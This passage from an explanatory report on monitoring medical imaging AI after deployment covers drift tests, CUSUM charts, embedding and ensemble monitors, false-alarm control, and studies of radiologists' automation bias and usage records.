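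For continuous values such as age or exposure, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest difference between two samples in the share of examinations below any given value. If 40% of last year's patients and 52% of this month's were under 60, and no other age gives a wider gap, the test statistic is 0.12. With 500 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.09 only 5% of the time.

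*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) reports that AP views rose from less than 20% of chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital to more than 40% by mid-2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The heart looks larger on an AP view, and a research model became much worse at recognising an enlarged heart over the same period. Anyone monitoring the header field that records the view would have seen the change and could have made a good guess at its effect.

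However, headers don't record every change in an image. Some unrecorded changes are invisible to people but may affect a model (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, *CheXstray*, 2022).

### Image embeddings

Monitoring software looks for changes in the pixels by using a neural network to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. Similar images get similar lists. The software then compares recent embeddings with those of a reference set, usually images from a period when the hospital knew how well the AI performed. The network has to stay fixed. Merkow and colleagues explain that retraining it changes what the numbers mean, which makes every earlier comparison invalid.

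Many of the numbers in an embedding rise and fall together, so testing them one at a time wastes information. Hotelling's T² tests the averages of several measures at once:

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − μ)

Here n is the number of new images, x̄ their average embedding and μ the reference average. S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the embedding varies and how closely the numbers move together. For example, two numbers might have a correlation of 0.9, and their averages might each have moved by one standard error, which is unremarkable for either alone. T² is about 1 if both averages rose, but 20 if one rose and the other fell, which is far above the 5% limit of about 6 because the two numbers normally rise and fall together. The test needs more reference images than there are numbers in the embedding, so a hospital usually has to condense a long embedding first.

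Another approach is to train a network to tell new images from reference images. If it does better than guessing on images it hasn't seen before, the two sets differ. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested this on 130,486 photographs of the retina in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. With 500 training images and 500 test images from each set, the network detected simulated changes in image quality and in patients' other illnesses every time. With 30,000 training images, it detected a change in patients' sex, which people can't see in a retinal photograph, only 79% of the time. It needed only about 150 images from each set to detect a switch to images of worse quality than any in the reference set. The number of images a hospital needs therefore depends heavily on what has changed, which it doesn't know in advance.

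### Scores and flag rates

The AI's own output is usually the easiest signal to collect. A hospital that receives only flags can chart the flag rate, as the London breast-screening team did when it noticed within two weeks that the AI was recalling too many women. A hospital that receives the scores can compare their whole distribution. Guan and colleagues suggest tracking how confident and how stable the model's outputs are.

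Jensen-Shannon divergence is one way to compare two sets of scores. The software sorts each set into bins, giving the shares P and Q, and takes the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2. It then measures how far each set lies from that average:

JSD = ½ Σ P·log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q·log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If half of the scores used to be low and half high, and 70% are now low, the divergence is only 0.03. The number means little by itself, so a hospital has to learn from its own data which values are normal.

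*Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) shows weekly divergence for a single scanner. A software update in week 6 preceded an alarm in week 7. Use of the triage AI stopped while staff fixed preprocessing errors, and by week 10 the divergence had returned to normal. The example shows how the method should work, but one scanner over a few weeks can't establish how often it would raise false alarms.

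### Adding up small changes

A monthly flag rate is calculated separately each month, so a small but lasting rise may never look unusual in any single month. A CUSUM chart accumulates evidence from one examination to the next. The risk-adjusted version also accounts for differences in how likely the AI is to flag each patient.

For each examination, the hospital needs p, the probability of a flag if nothing has changed. It also chooses R, the odds ratio it wants to detect. The odds of a flag are p/(1 − p). If they have been multiplied by R, the probability of a flag becomes:

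p₁ = R·p / (1 − p + R·p)

The chart compares how likely each result is with and without the change. For a flag, the ratio is p₁/p = R/(1 − p + R·p). For an examination without a flag, it is (1 − p₁)/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p + R·p). Taking logarithms lets the hospital add the evidence instead of multiplying it, and a single formula then covers both results, with y as 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise:

W = y·ln(R) − ln(1 − p + R·p)

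After each examination, the hospital adds W to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero so that a negative sum from a long quiet period can't hide a later rise. The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit, h.

With p = 0.10 and R = 2, a flag adds 0.598 and an examination without one subtracts 0.095. If the odds have doubled, the AI flags 18.2% of examinations, and the sum rises by an average of 0.031 per examination. It reaches h = 4 after roughly 130 examinations, or a little sooner because of the resets at zero. If nothing has changed, the same chart gives a false alarm about once in 2,500 examinations. Raising h to 6 delays the true alarm by about 65 examinations but makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) describes the general aim of a control chart as keeping false alarms below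 a chosen rate and detecting important changes as fast as that limit allows.

The hospital needs a separate chart to detect a fall in the flag rate. With R = 0.5, this chart takes about 270 examinations to signal if the odds of a flag halve, twice as long as for a doubling. But if the AI stops flagging altogether, perhaps because it is receiving scans taken before the contrast injection, the chart signals after 78 examinations.

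The method adjusts for risk by using a separate p for each patient group. The pulmonary embolism tool in the earlier example flags 17.8% of emergency patients and 6.7% of cancer patients having follow-up scans. If the hospital used a single p for everyone, a month with more emergency patients could look like a fault. With separate values, a flag adds 0.53 for an emergency patient and 0.63 for a follow-up patient, and a change in the mix of patients has no effect on average.

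Adjustment can also hide a fault. If the hospital estimated a separate p for each version of the scanner software, the extra flags from a bad upgrade would count as normal on the chart. It makes sense to adjust for who the patients are, but not for the equipment the chart is supposed to check.

### Missed disease barely moves the flag rate

Suppose a tool has 95% specificity and 2% of patients have the disease. At 90% sensitivity, the tool flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of examinations. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the tool misses twice as many patients with the disease, but the flag rate falls only to 6.5%. In a month with 1,000 examinations, that is two fewer flags, and chance alone commonly moves the total by eight.

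The table uses the sample-size formula from the audit section for the flag rate, with the same error rates. The last column shows how many examinations would contain the 69 diseased patients an audit needs.

| Prevalence | Flag rate at 90% sensitivity | Flag rate at 80% sensitivity | Examinations needed, flag rate only | Examinations needed, diagnoses known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.85% | 5.75% | 338,000 | 6,900 |
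| 2% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 96,000 | 3,450 |
| 10% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 7,100 | 690 |
| 30% | 30.5% | 27.5% | 1,400 | 230 |

At 2% prevalence and 1,000 examinations a month, a hospital would need eight years to detect from the flag rate what it could find with an audit in three and a half months. The eight-year estimate also assumes that specificity stays constant. If specificity fell from 95% to 94.8%, the extra false alarms would offset the missing flags, and the flag rate would stay at 6.7%.

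A failure that affects only patients with the disease is hard to detect even when the hospital compares all the scores instead of just the flags. If 2% of patients have the disease, a change in their scores can move the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic by at most 0.02, even if every one of them goes from the top of the scale to the bottom. Detecting a difference that small takes more than 9,000 examinations in each sample.

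Monitoring the flag rate therefore works well for detecting false positives and gross failures, but poorly for detecting missed disease unless the disease is common. Most of the failures that hospitals have caught this way, including those in Aberdeen and London, involved too many flags. That may be partly because the method is worse at detecting missed disease.

### Extra models as a second opinion

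To find missed disease without a diagnosis, a hospital needs some other judgement on each image. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes an Ensembled Monitoring Model built for this purpose. Five neural networks, each trained to detect bleeding in the head, analyse the same CT scan as the commercial AI, and the monitor counts how many agree with it. This works without access to the commercial product's internal workings.

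When the AI reports a bleed, confidence in the result rises if all five models agree and falls if two or fewer agree. When the AI reports no bleed, confidence falls only if all five disagree.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 head CTs. All five of its models agreed with a correct result from an FDA-cleared AI in 1,479 cases, mostly obvious bleeds or clearly normal brains. In 138 cases, all five agreed with a wrong result. That is 23% of the AI's 592 errors, though Fang and colleagues describe it as a small share, 4%, of all the scans. The share was higher for missed bleeds, at 21 of 60, or 35%. The wrong results that all five agreed with mostly involved very subtle bleeds or harmless features that closely resembled one. Separately trained models still have difficulty with the same images, just as radiologists and AI do.

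The benefit also depends on prevalence. The table shows how much accuracy would improve, in relative terms, if radiologists corrected every error among the low-confidence results. It also shows the percentage of false alarms, which are correct results that the monitor flagged.

| Prevalence of bleeding | AI reports a bleed: gain / false alarms | AI reports no bleed: gain / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
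| 30% | 4.7% / 0.89% | 3.4% / 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% / 0.45% | 1.4% / 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% / 0.14% | 0.41% / 1.4% |

At low prevalence, the monitor is very useful for catching false positives but adds little when the AI finds nothing, because nearly all of those results are already correct. The gains are upper limits because they depend on a radiologist looking again and getting the answer right. No radiologists used the monitor in this test.

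A hospital could also chart the average agreement each week, and a sustained fall would be a more specific warning than a change in the flag rate. The main obstacle is the number of labelled scans needed for training. Fang and colleagues trained their models on 18,370 scans, and performance levelled off only after about 10,000. Few hospitals have that many labelled scans for each tool they use, so most would probably need to share such a monitor or buy one.

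### Putting the signals into one number

Separate charts for dozens of header fields, embeddings and scores quickly become too many to follow. CheXstray, which Soin and colleagues published in 2022, was an early attempt to combine them for chest X-rays. It compares each measure over a sliding window of 30 days with a reference period, then calculates a weighted sum:

Combined score = Σ wᵢ (dᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

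Here dᵢ is the current result for measure i, and mᵢ and sᵢ are its average and standard deviation under normal conditions. The weight wᵢ is larger for measures that tracked the model's accuracy in validation data.

Soin and colleagues tested the combined score by simulating routing failures on a Spanish collection of X-rays. When they added side views to a model trained only on frontal ones, its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and the score fell too. With side views alone, the AUC was about 0.75, and the score fell further. They then added three children's X-rays for every original one. The score fell steeply, while the model's accuracy fell much less. They considered this desirable because AI tools usually aren't cleared for children. All of these failures were very large, and checking the view position or age in the header would have caught them on the first image.

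MMC+, the successor described by Merkow and colleagues, measures the distance between distributions instead of using statistical tests, and takes its embeddings from a ready-made medical network. They ran it on 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. The score was steady until mid-March 2020, when it rose sharply just after the state declared a COVID-19 emergency, and it stayed high afterward.

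A hospital has to choose an alarm limit before it has seen any drift. Merkow and colleagues used Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any quantity, whatever its distribution, can lie far above its average. For a score with a standard deviation of 1 and a chosen false-alarm probability p, the limit is:

T = √((1 − p)/p)

With p = 0.01, T is √99, or about 10. This limit gave no false alarms before the emergency declaration, but the 234 windows from that period overlap so much that they amount to only about eight separate months.

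The limit of 10 is also very high for a local fault. MMC+ gives equal weight to header fields, embeddings and model outputs, so if only one of the three changes, it has to move by 30 of its normal standard deviations before the total reaches the limit. COVID-19 changed all three together, but a new reconstruction filter on a single scanner might not bring the total close to 10. A hospital that relied on the combined score alone could therefore miss failures specific to it, so it is worth charting the components separately too.

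Once conditions have settled, the hospital can choose a new reference period. Merkow and colleagues did this with data from late 2020, and the score returned to its normal range. They recommend an audit first, which is essential because a new reference period stops the alarm even if nobody has fixed the AI.

### Do drift alarms mean the AI is less accurate?

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. Their drift detector picked up the first wave of COVID-19 after a delay, but the average AUC of the monitored model hardly changed, partly because an average over 14 findings can hide a change in one. In their simulated shifts, results for individual findings were more sensitive than the averages. Kore and colleagues see drift detection as a way to decide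 when to re-evaluate a model, a more modest use than measuring its accuracy.

In the MMC+ study, the link with accuracy was stronger but uneven. The table shows how often the AUC for four findings stayed within three standard deviations of its reference average.

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ at 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Fluid around the lung | 100% | 89% |
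| Pneumothorax | 100% | 100% |

The model became worse at detecting enlarged heart but better at detecting lung opacity. An alarm therefore meant that accuracy had become less predictable and might have risen or fallen. Merkow and colleagues call a high score a sensitive but not specific sign of a change in performance. "Sensitive" overstates the result for enlarged heart, since its AUC was outside the normal range in 29% of windows without an alarm. Four team members work for Microsoft, which develops monitoring products and has applied for a patent on related methods.

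Comparing the detection results in the retinal study by Koch and colleagues with the accuracy of its disease classifier shows the same problem. The change in image quality was easy to detect, yet the classifier's sensitivity was 67% on excellent images and 66% on adequate ones. The change towards patients with other illnesses was also easy to detect, but sensitivity was higher in those patients, at 82% compared with 58%. In either case, an alarm would have correctly signalled a change in the images but wrongly suggested that the classifier was missing more disease. Sensitivity did range from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so some changes in the patient mix would greatly affect how much disease is missed.

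*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these questions. A classifier's final layer turns the embedding into scores, and some changes to the embedding don't affect those scores. In six tests, Badea and colleagues altered the embeddings of two chest X-ray models so that the outputs stayed the same to many decimal places. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the output monitor raised none.

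They also altered the X-rays in 30 ways, including blurring them, adding noise and lowering the contrast. The embedding monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To see which signals predicted harm, they measured how much each alteration changed the model's Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what was true. The shift in the model's average probabilities predicted this change with an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for a guess based on the average harm from other types of alteration. The embedding signals did no better than that guess.

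The advantage of monitoring outputs reversed for other measures. An embedding signal was best at predicting the loss of AUC, while the shift in average probabilities did worse than the guess. AUC depends only on how the model ranks cases, so average probabilities can shift without changing it.

Both models performed poorly on these images, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the team's preset minimum of 0.75. Two further models with AUCs of about 0.77 showed the same separation between embedding and output alarms. Artificial blur is also very different from a real scanner upgrade. A hospital monitoring a commercial tool usually has to take embeddings from a different network, so they may be even less related to what the tool uses.

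A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to audit the AI earlier than planned, but it isn't enough by itself to conclude that the AI has failed. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the AI is working.

### One hospital's data or everyone's?

Suppose a manufacturer pools results from ten hospitals of equal size, each with a flag rate of 10%. If a fault at one hospital doubles the odds of a flag there, that hospital's rate rises to 18.2%, but the pooled rate rises only to 10.8%.

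In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) tested local monitoring in a simulation. They used scores from a model that predicts from breast MRI whether chemotherapy will eliminate a tumour. They divided the scores among four sites, added artificial shifts, and used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to look for the shifts either in the pooled scores or at each site. The F1-score combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of real shifts that cause an alarm, with 1 being a perfect score.

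| Monitoring and reference data | Shifts detected | Unshifted batches without an alarm | F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 55% | 93% | 0.671 |
| Each site, compared with its own first live scores | 66% | 80% | 0.685 |
| Each site, compared with all sites' validation scores | 90% | 65% | 0.723 |
| Each site, with a shared reference that adapts to the site | 82% | 79% | 0.743 |
| Each site, compared with its own validation scores | 86% | 86% | 0.774 |

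Site-specific monitoring had F1-scores 1.4 to 10.3 percentage points higher than pooled monitoring (the paper writes these differences as percentages). The gain came from detecting more shifts, but false alarms also increased. Local monitoring with a shared reference produced the most false alarms, probably because it treats ordinary differences between sites as drift.

The largest gain requires validation data from the hospital itself, which is another reason to begin in shadow mode. A hospital that starts charting on the first live day matches the second row, where the gain was smallest. None of these differences is very reliable, because the results varied widely between simulations and two of the four sites had only 11 and 14 patients in their reference data.

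The same argument applies to departments within a hospital. Merkow and colleagues found a sharp, lasting shift in the emergency department in March 2020. In an outpatient operating room, the main effect was fewer X-rays, followed by a 50-day gap, with no lasting shift. A single chart for the whole hospital would not have shown this difference. But splitting the data leaves fewer images per chart. When Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the proportion of men, they detected a 40% increase in samples of 4,000 X-rays, but in samples of 500 they detected none of the increases they tried.

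### Keeping false alarms under control

Splitting the data also creates more charts. A hospital that tracks two measures for each of five tools on each of four scanners has 40 charts. If each chart has a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, staff will investigate an average of two false alarms a month and will probably soon stop taking alarms seriously.

Dolin and colleagues argue for tests with stated error rates, partly because few manufacturers plan how to monitor their tools after deployment. A review they cite found such plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools. With a stated rate, a hospital can work out in advance how many alarms it will have to investigate, and someone else can repeat the test and get the same answer. They also want separate tests for a change in the data and for a loss of performance. The results above support this, since a data alarm gives little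 information about accuracy.

The usual way to correct for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of charts. With 40 charts and a total rate of 5%, a chart raises an alarm only if its p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing has changed) is below 0.00125. This limits false alarms but misses many real changes. A hospital can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/40. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then raises an alarm for that chart and every chart with a smaller p-value.

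Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.003. Bonferroni gives an alarm only for 0.0005. The limits for the false discovery rate are 0.00125, 0.0025 and 0.00375, so all three charts give an alarm. For continuous monitoring, Dolin and colleagues recommend newer versions of this approach, such as SAFFRON, which handles tests that arrive one after another.

A monitor with the correct error rate can still raise alarms about unimportant changes. In the chi-squared example, a rise in AP views from 20% to 24% among 1,000 X-rays gave a total of 10. Among 100,000 X-rays, a rise from 20% to 20.4% gives the same total, although it could hardly matter to any patient. Merkow and colleagues found that monitors based on p-values regularly raised alarms at their hospital when nothing substantial had changed, which is why MMC+ measures the size of a shift instead. A hospital can combine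 the two approaches and investigate only changes that are statistically significant and larger than a minimum size it has chosen.

The stated error rates for most of these tests also depend on examinations being independent. But an inpatient may have a chest X-ray every day, and 100 X-rays from 20 patients contain less information than 100 from different patients. The real false-alarm rate can then be well above the stated one. A hospital can check this by running its charts on a past year in which it knows of no problems and counting the alarms.

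The check for unknown header values needs none of this. It only tests whether a value, such as a software version, is on the list, so the hospital can run it on every image from every scanner, and each alert will at least correspond to a real change in what the header records.

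## How can a hospital tell whether staff are using the tool as intended?

Image headers, pixels and scores describe the AI's inputs and outputs, but its effect on patients also depends on what radiologists do with the result. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore asks hospitals to check whether all users are using a tool as clinically intended. To do this, a hospital first has to write down the intended use. For example, radiologists should open flagged scans sooner if the AI is a triage tool, and look at the images before the AI result if it is a second reader.

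Few hospitals seem to check in any detail whether staff use the tool as intended. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method was to manually compare AI results with radiologists' reports, which shows how often the two agree but not how the radiologist reached the answer.

### Why the same tool can have different effects at two hospitals

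In the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Eleven of the radiologists were inexperienced, eleven moderately experienced and five very experienced, according to the publisher's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023).

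| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show what the radiologists would have done without a suggestion.

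Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) later made that comparison with a commercial product in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with the AI and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The AI had falsely flagged a spot on ten of the scans. The readers were in groups of three, so each group gave 30 ratings of the falsely flagged spots.

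| Without AI → with AI | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the spot as certainly normal (of 30) | 19 → 7 | 18 → 14 | 19 → 19 |
| Recommended a follow-up test for it (of 30) | 10 → 22 | 11 → 12 | 11 → 9 |
| Real aneurysms found | 69% → 100% | 97% → 97% | 94% → 97% |
| Average reading time (seconds) | 228 → 164 | 157 → 126 | 154 → 118 |

Suppose trainees like these read the scans at one hospital and specialists read them at another. With the AI, the trainees would recommend about 40 more follow-up tests for every 100 false flags, and the specialists would recommend no more than before. But the trainees would also find many more aneurysms. An evaluation at one hospital would therefore be a poor guide to the tool's effect at the other, even if their patients and scanners were identical. The exact numbers are uncertain because each group had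 only three readers, and Dratsch and colleagues did find an effect in very experienced readers.

The evidence on workload is less consistent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, cites some research in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and some in which they relied on it less. The effort needed to reject a suggestion may matter more. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one if doing so took extra work or if they already viewed AI favourably. Staff could therefore accept more flags at a hospital where rejecting one takes three clicks than at a hospital where it takes a single click.

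Some radiologists reject good advice because it came from a machine, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024) calls algorithmic aversion. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), a survey of 65 radiologists, half trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and only two people trusted it when it didn't. Radiologists who trust a tool only when it agrees with them would gain little from even an excellent one. Radiologists also differ in how often they accept suggestions from the same product. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists accepted 68%, 66% and 41% of the AI's suggestions.

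### What usage records can and cannot show

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI result arrived and when the radiologist opened the scan | Whether triage could have worked | Whether the radiologist acted on the alert |
| AI result opened or hovered over | Whether the radiologist looked at the AI's evidence | Whether it changed the diagnosis |
| AI result accepted, edited or rejected | The radiologist's stated response | Whether the response was correct, or just the quickest click |
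| Agreement between AI and report | How often the two match | What the radiologist would have reported without the AI |
| Agreement over time | That behaviour, cases or staff have changed | Which of them has changed |
| Reading time | A change in how people work | Whether faster reading is efficient or careless |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is the largest study of these records in live use. It covers 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at eight sites of one US health system, which introduced an AI tool between 2019 and 2022. The tool moves scans it flags as positive to the top of the reading list. But for the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so in practice the tool served as a second check and hardly ever as triage. These timestamps make it unlikely that faster triage helped each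 radiologist read more scans per month after the AI arrived, which the paper suggests as one reason for the increase.

The records of hovering are harder to interpret. Radiologists who hovered over about 26% of the alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive results. Those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suspect that the 8% group ignored the alerts and the 45% group examined them critically, which would mean that opposite habits produced the same agreement rate. The log also recorded every hover as lasting one minute, so it can't be used to tell a glance from a careful look.

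Staff may accept a result without believing it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it. The Mayo Clinic also found that some clicks were mistakes.

A hospital can learn especially little about an individual radiologist from how often they agree with the AI's negative results. In the US study, radiologists reported a clot in only about 1.8% of the scans that the AI called negative. The average radiologist read about ten scans a month, roughly nine of them AI-negative, and so would contradict a negative result about twice a year. Someone who accepted every negative result without looking would never contradict one, but by chance, neither would about one in eight careful radiologists over a year. A hospital therefore can't use a year of these figures to identify the person most likely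 to miss a clot.

Reading time is also a poor test of carelessness. The very experienced readers in the aneurysm experiment were 23% faster with the AI, but its false flags did not mislead them. Practice alone can also make people faster. RSNA reports that reading times fell during the mammography experiment.

### A monitoring trial at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, September 2026) tested a platform that tracks staff agreement, changes in the images and changes in the AI's outputs. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary results. The trial was a simulation in which two commercial AI products analysed stored chest X-rays, 898 from one NHS trust and 564 from another. Results usually appeared on the dashboard within about 20 seconds, which was fast enough for live use.

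At each trust, four readers reviewed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions of 18 over three months. Two readers used one product and two used the other. For each X-ray, they could accept the AI's output or reject it and choose a reason from a list.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Experienced reporting radiographers, in dedicated sessions | Senior trainee radiologists, alongside clinical and on-call work |
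| Range of agreement rates | 44–89% | 56–100% |
| Session coefficient | −0.010 (P = .721) | 0.074 (P = .020) |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.066 to 0.046 | 0.012 to 0.137 |
| Agreement implied by the model, start → end | 72% → 70% | 70% → 82% |
| Readers who crossed a control limit | None | None |

The session coefficient is the change in the log odds of agreement from one session to the next. At site 2, the odds rose by about 8% with each session. Luis and colleagues also kept a CUSUM chart of each reader's agreement. The chart for one reader at site 2 rose towards the upper limit, another drifted steadily downward, and the other two showed no lasting trend.

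The regression found a rise where the charts did not because it pooled all four readers, while each chart had only 180 decisions. But the regression allowed only for different starting levels and assumed that all readers changed at the same rate, which they plainly did not, so the P-value probably overstates how certain the rise is. One reader's agreement rate in a session of 18 X-rays can also vary by about 20 percentage points either way by chance.

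The abstract says the rise suggests "evolving automation bias", but the results section says the design can't distinguish bias from justified trust, because the trial had no reference standard. The trial also can't show why the sites differed, since their readers had different professions, experience and working conditions. Luis and colleagues did not grade the X-rays by difficulty, so later sessions may have contained easier ones.

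How often readers press the accept button also depends on how many findings the AI reports, because they had to agree with everything it reported. If a reader agrees with each finding 97% of the time, independently of the others, they will accept 91% of outputs with three findings but only 74% of those with ten. A product update that added findings would therefore lower the acceptance rate even if readers trusted the AI as much as before.

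The image check covered only site 1 and flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays as outliers. Luis and colleagues report that 90% of these had real quality problems, but they give the categories out of 66 and don't explain the difference between 78 and 66. Of the 66, 43 had poor positioning, 16 had implants or medical devices, and 12 had artefacts, with some X-rays in more than one category. The number of outliers shows little about image quality at the site, because the method set its threshold just above the 90th percentile of the site's own images and would flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection.

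The flag-rate charts, which again covered only site 1 and were adjusted for age and sex, were stable for most findings. One product flagged more cases of diffuse upper airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung) than expected, and fewer cases of aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta (both changes in the body's main artery). The other flagged more cases of mediastinal mass (a growth in the centre of the chest). Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and Luis and colleagues did not correct for running many of them. If the two products reported 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, one for increases and one for decreases in each finding, and about four false alarms by chance, which matches the four signals they found.

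Site 2 has no results for images or flag rates because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and the team tried to extract it too late. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving. A hospital should keep the data at least until its next audit, because the audit may reveal a problem that began months earlier.

The trial shows that a platform can collect these measures at two hospitals. It does not show that the platform catches failures, because nobody introduced a known fault to test whether the platform would raise an alarm. Staff of Newton's Tree, which supplies the platform, co-wrote the paper, so an independent test would be valuable.

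### Justified trust or over-reliance?

Agreement rose more in the US pulmonary embolism study. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say this could reflect either learning or automation bias. Staff turnover might also contribute, because the average radiologist appears in the data for only 1.7 years.

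Radiologists may change how they use a tool because they have learned its weaknesses. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), radiologists described discovering where a tool often goes wrong and checking those findings more carefully. How often a reader should agree with the AI also depends on the reader. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), which compares readers in Singapore with an AI, the AI was right in 67% of its disagreements with junior residents but 55% of those with consultants. A junior resident who accepts the AI more often than a consultant does may therefore be using it sensibly.

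Suppose an AI makes 1,000 positive flags a year and 900 are correct. Agreement could rise from 70% to 88% in two very different ways.

| | First year | Second year, after learning | Second year, with over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags accepted (of 900) | 660 | 870 | 790 |
| Wrong flags accepted (of 100) | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| Agreement | 70% | 88% | 88% |

A hospital that audited the tool in shadow mode can compare the share of flags that were correct in that audit (the positive predictive value) with the share radiologists now accept. If 80% were correct and radiologists accept 88%, they are accepting at least 80 wrong flags in every 1,000 flags, unless the positive predictive value has risen since the audit. An acceptance rate below the positive predictive value doesn't show whether radiologists are accepting wrong flags.

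A hospital can distinguish between the two explanations in the table by having a random sample of the accepted flags re-read blind. Of 100 accepted flags, about one would be wrong if staff had learned, compared with ten if they were over-relying on the tool. The re-reading should also include some cases that both the tool and the reader called negative, because over-reliance can make staff miss disease.

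Where the AI is a second reader, the hospital can record the radiologist's first opinion, the AI result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends. Outside radiology, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) studied doctors diagnosing ear disease from camera images. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, they accepted its advice 79% of the time. Judged against the reference standard, 96% of the diagnoses they switched to were correct, but only 32% were correct when they rejected the advice, so the high acceptance rate was not a sign of over-reliance and the doctors would have done better to trust the AI more.

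Test cases measure over-reliance most directly, because the hospital already knows that the AI is wrong. The hospital can collect old examinations in which an audit found an AI error, including both missed disease and false flags, and measure how often readers accept the error. A second group of readers should see the same examinations without the AI, since readers would misread some of them anyway. By the formula from the audit section, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of errors that readers accept takes 69 test readings. A department of 14 radiologists could reach that number if each read five cases, though it would learn very little about any individual.

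The Royal College of Radiologists recommends offline training in which staff practise overriding wrong results, and a hospital could score those sessions. People are probably more careful when they know they are being tested, so the score may underestimate over-reliance in daily work. Adding unmarked test cases to the ordinary reading list would be more realistic, but the hospital would have to tell staff it does this and keep the test reports out of patients' records. Wrong results should also stay rare on that list. If nearly a third were wrong, as in the mammography experiment, radiologists might start to distrust a tool that is usually right.

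## After an alarm, how is the cause found and what should be done?

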